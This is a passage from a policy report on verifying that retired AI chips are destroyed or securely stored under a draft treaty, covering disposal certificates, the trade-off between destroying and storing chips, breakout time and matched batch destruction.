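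In an AI server, the storage medium is normally a drive, because the fast memory attached to an AI chip loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A disposal firm could shred every drive, meet the strictest of the three standards and still sell eight working A100s from the same server. A data-wiping certificate is therefore not evidence that a processor cannot run again.

A certificate of recycling or destruction may be more informative, depending on its wording. If it records only the weight of equipment received, it does not identify any chip. If it lists the serial numbers of servers, the firm may still have removed the processors before handing them over. Recycling schemes also tend to encourage reuse where possible, which reduces waste but defeats the purpose of keeping retired chips out of use.

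A useful certificate for a verifier would list every processor, confirm that the firm destroyed the processors themselves, and name the method and the witness. The witness should be independent, because the owner pays the disposal firm and the firm can earn more by reselling a chip than by shredding it. Video would help investigators later if the identifiers were legible and the recording ran continuously from unpacking to shredding.

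### Whether to destroy or store

The 1,030 A100s would be worth about $10.6 million at the 2026 peak price, so destroying them would be expensive. Destruction also creates electronic waste, and the treaty's ban on salvage would make this worse. The technical body could reduce the waste by allowing owners to reuse fans, power supplies and ordinary drives, none of which performs AI calculations. However, the draft counts power supplies and cooling equipment as AI hardware, and some of those parts could help someone repair other servers.

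Storage preserves the chips for legitimate use, such as replacing failed chips in a hospital's or university's cluster. Stored chips could become more valuable under the draft treaty, which would let governments limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. But that provision is also meant to prevent stockpiles that would let a country leave the treaty and quickly build a dangerous system. An agreement that allowed reserves would probably have to count them against each country's production allowance.

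Chips held in reserve also lose value as they age and more efficient chips replace them. An owner who expects to need spares next year has a good reason to store them, but one with no plan for the chips may only be delaying their disposal while somebody pays to guard them.

Scher and colleagues consider destroying existing chips to increase the "breakout time", the time between a group deciding to build a superintelligence and succeeding. Without existing chips, the group would first have to set up chip production, which is slow and hard to hide. They conclude that this benefit does not clearly justify giving up all AI chips, because they think governments can track chips and verify their use. Their argument concerns chips that people still want to use. Owners lose much less by destroying hardware they no longer need, so the case for destroying it is stronger.

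The case is strongest if the agreement might collapse. Under Article XV of the draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A government determined to build a forbidden system could ignore both duties. If it had 10,300 A100s switched off in place, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP about nine days after switching them back on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

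They suggest that worried governments could install switches that let each side disable the other's clusters, require several countries to approve a chip's continued operation, or move important hardware to a third country. The first two would be difficult on old chips without secure built-in controls. Storage in a third country requires no new technology, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if their owner left the agreement. But the owner would have slower access to its spares and would have to trust the host not to favour a rival.

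A country that destroyed its retired chips while its rival kept an equal number in storage would be at a disadvantage if the agreement then failed. To avoid this, the two sides could destroy their chips in small matching batches, with inspectors confirming each batch before the next is destroyed. The batches would have to match in computing capacity rather than number of chips.
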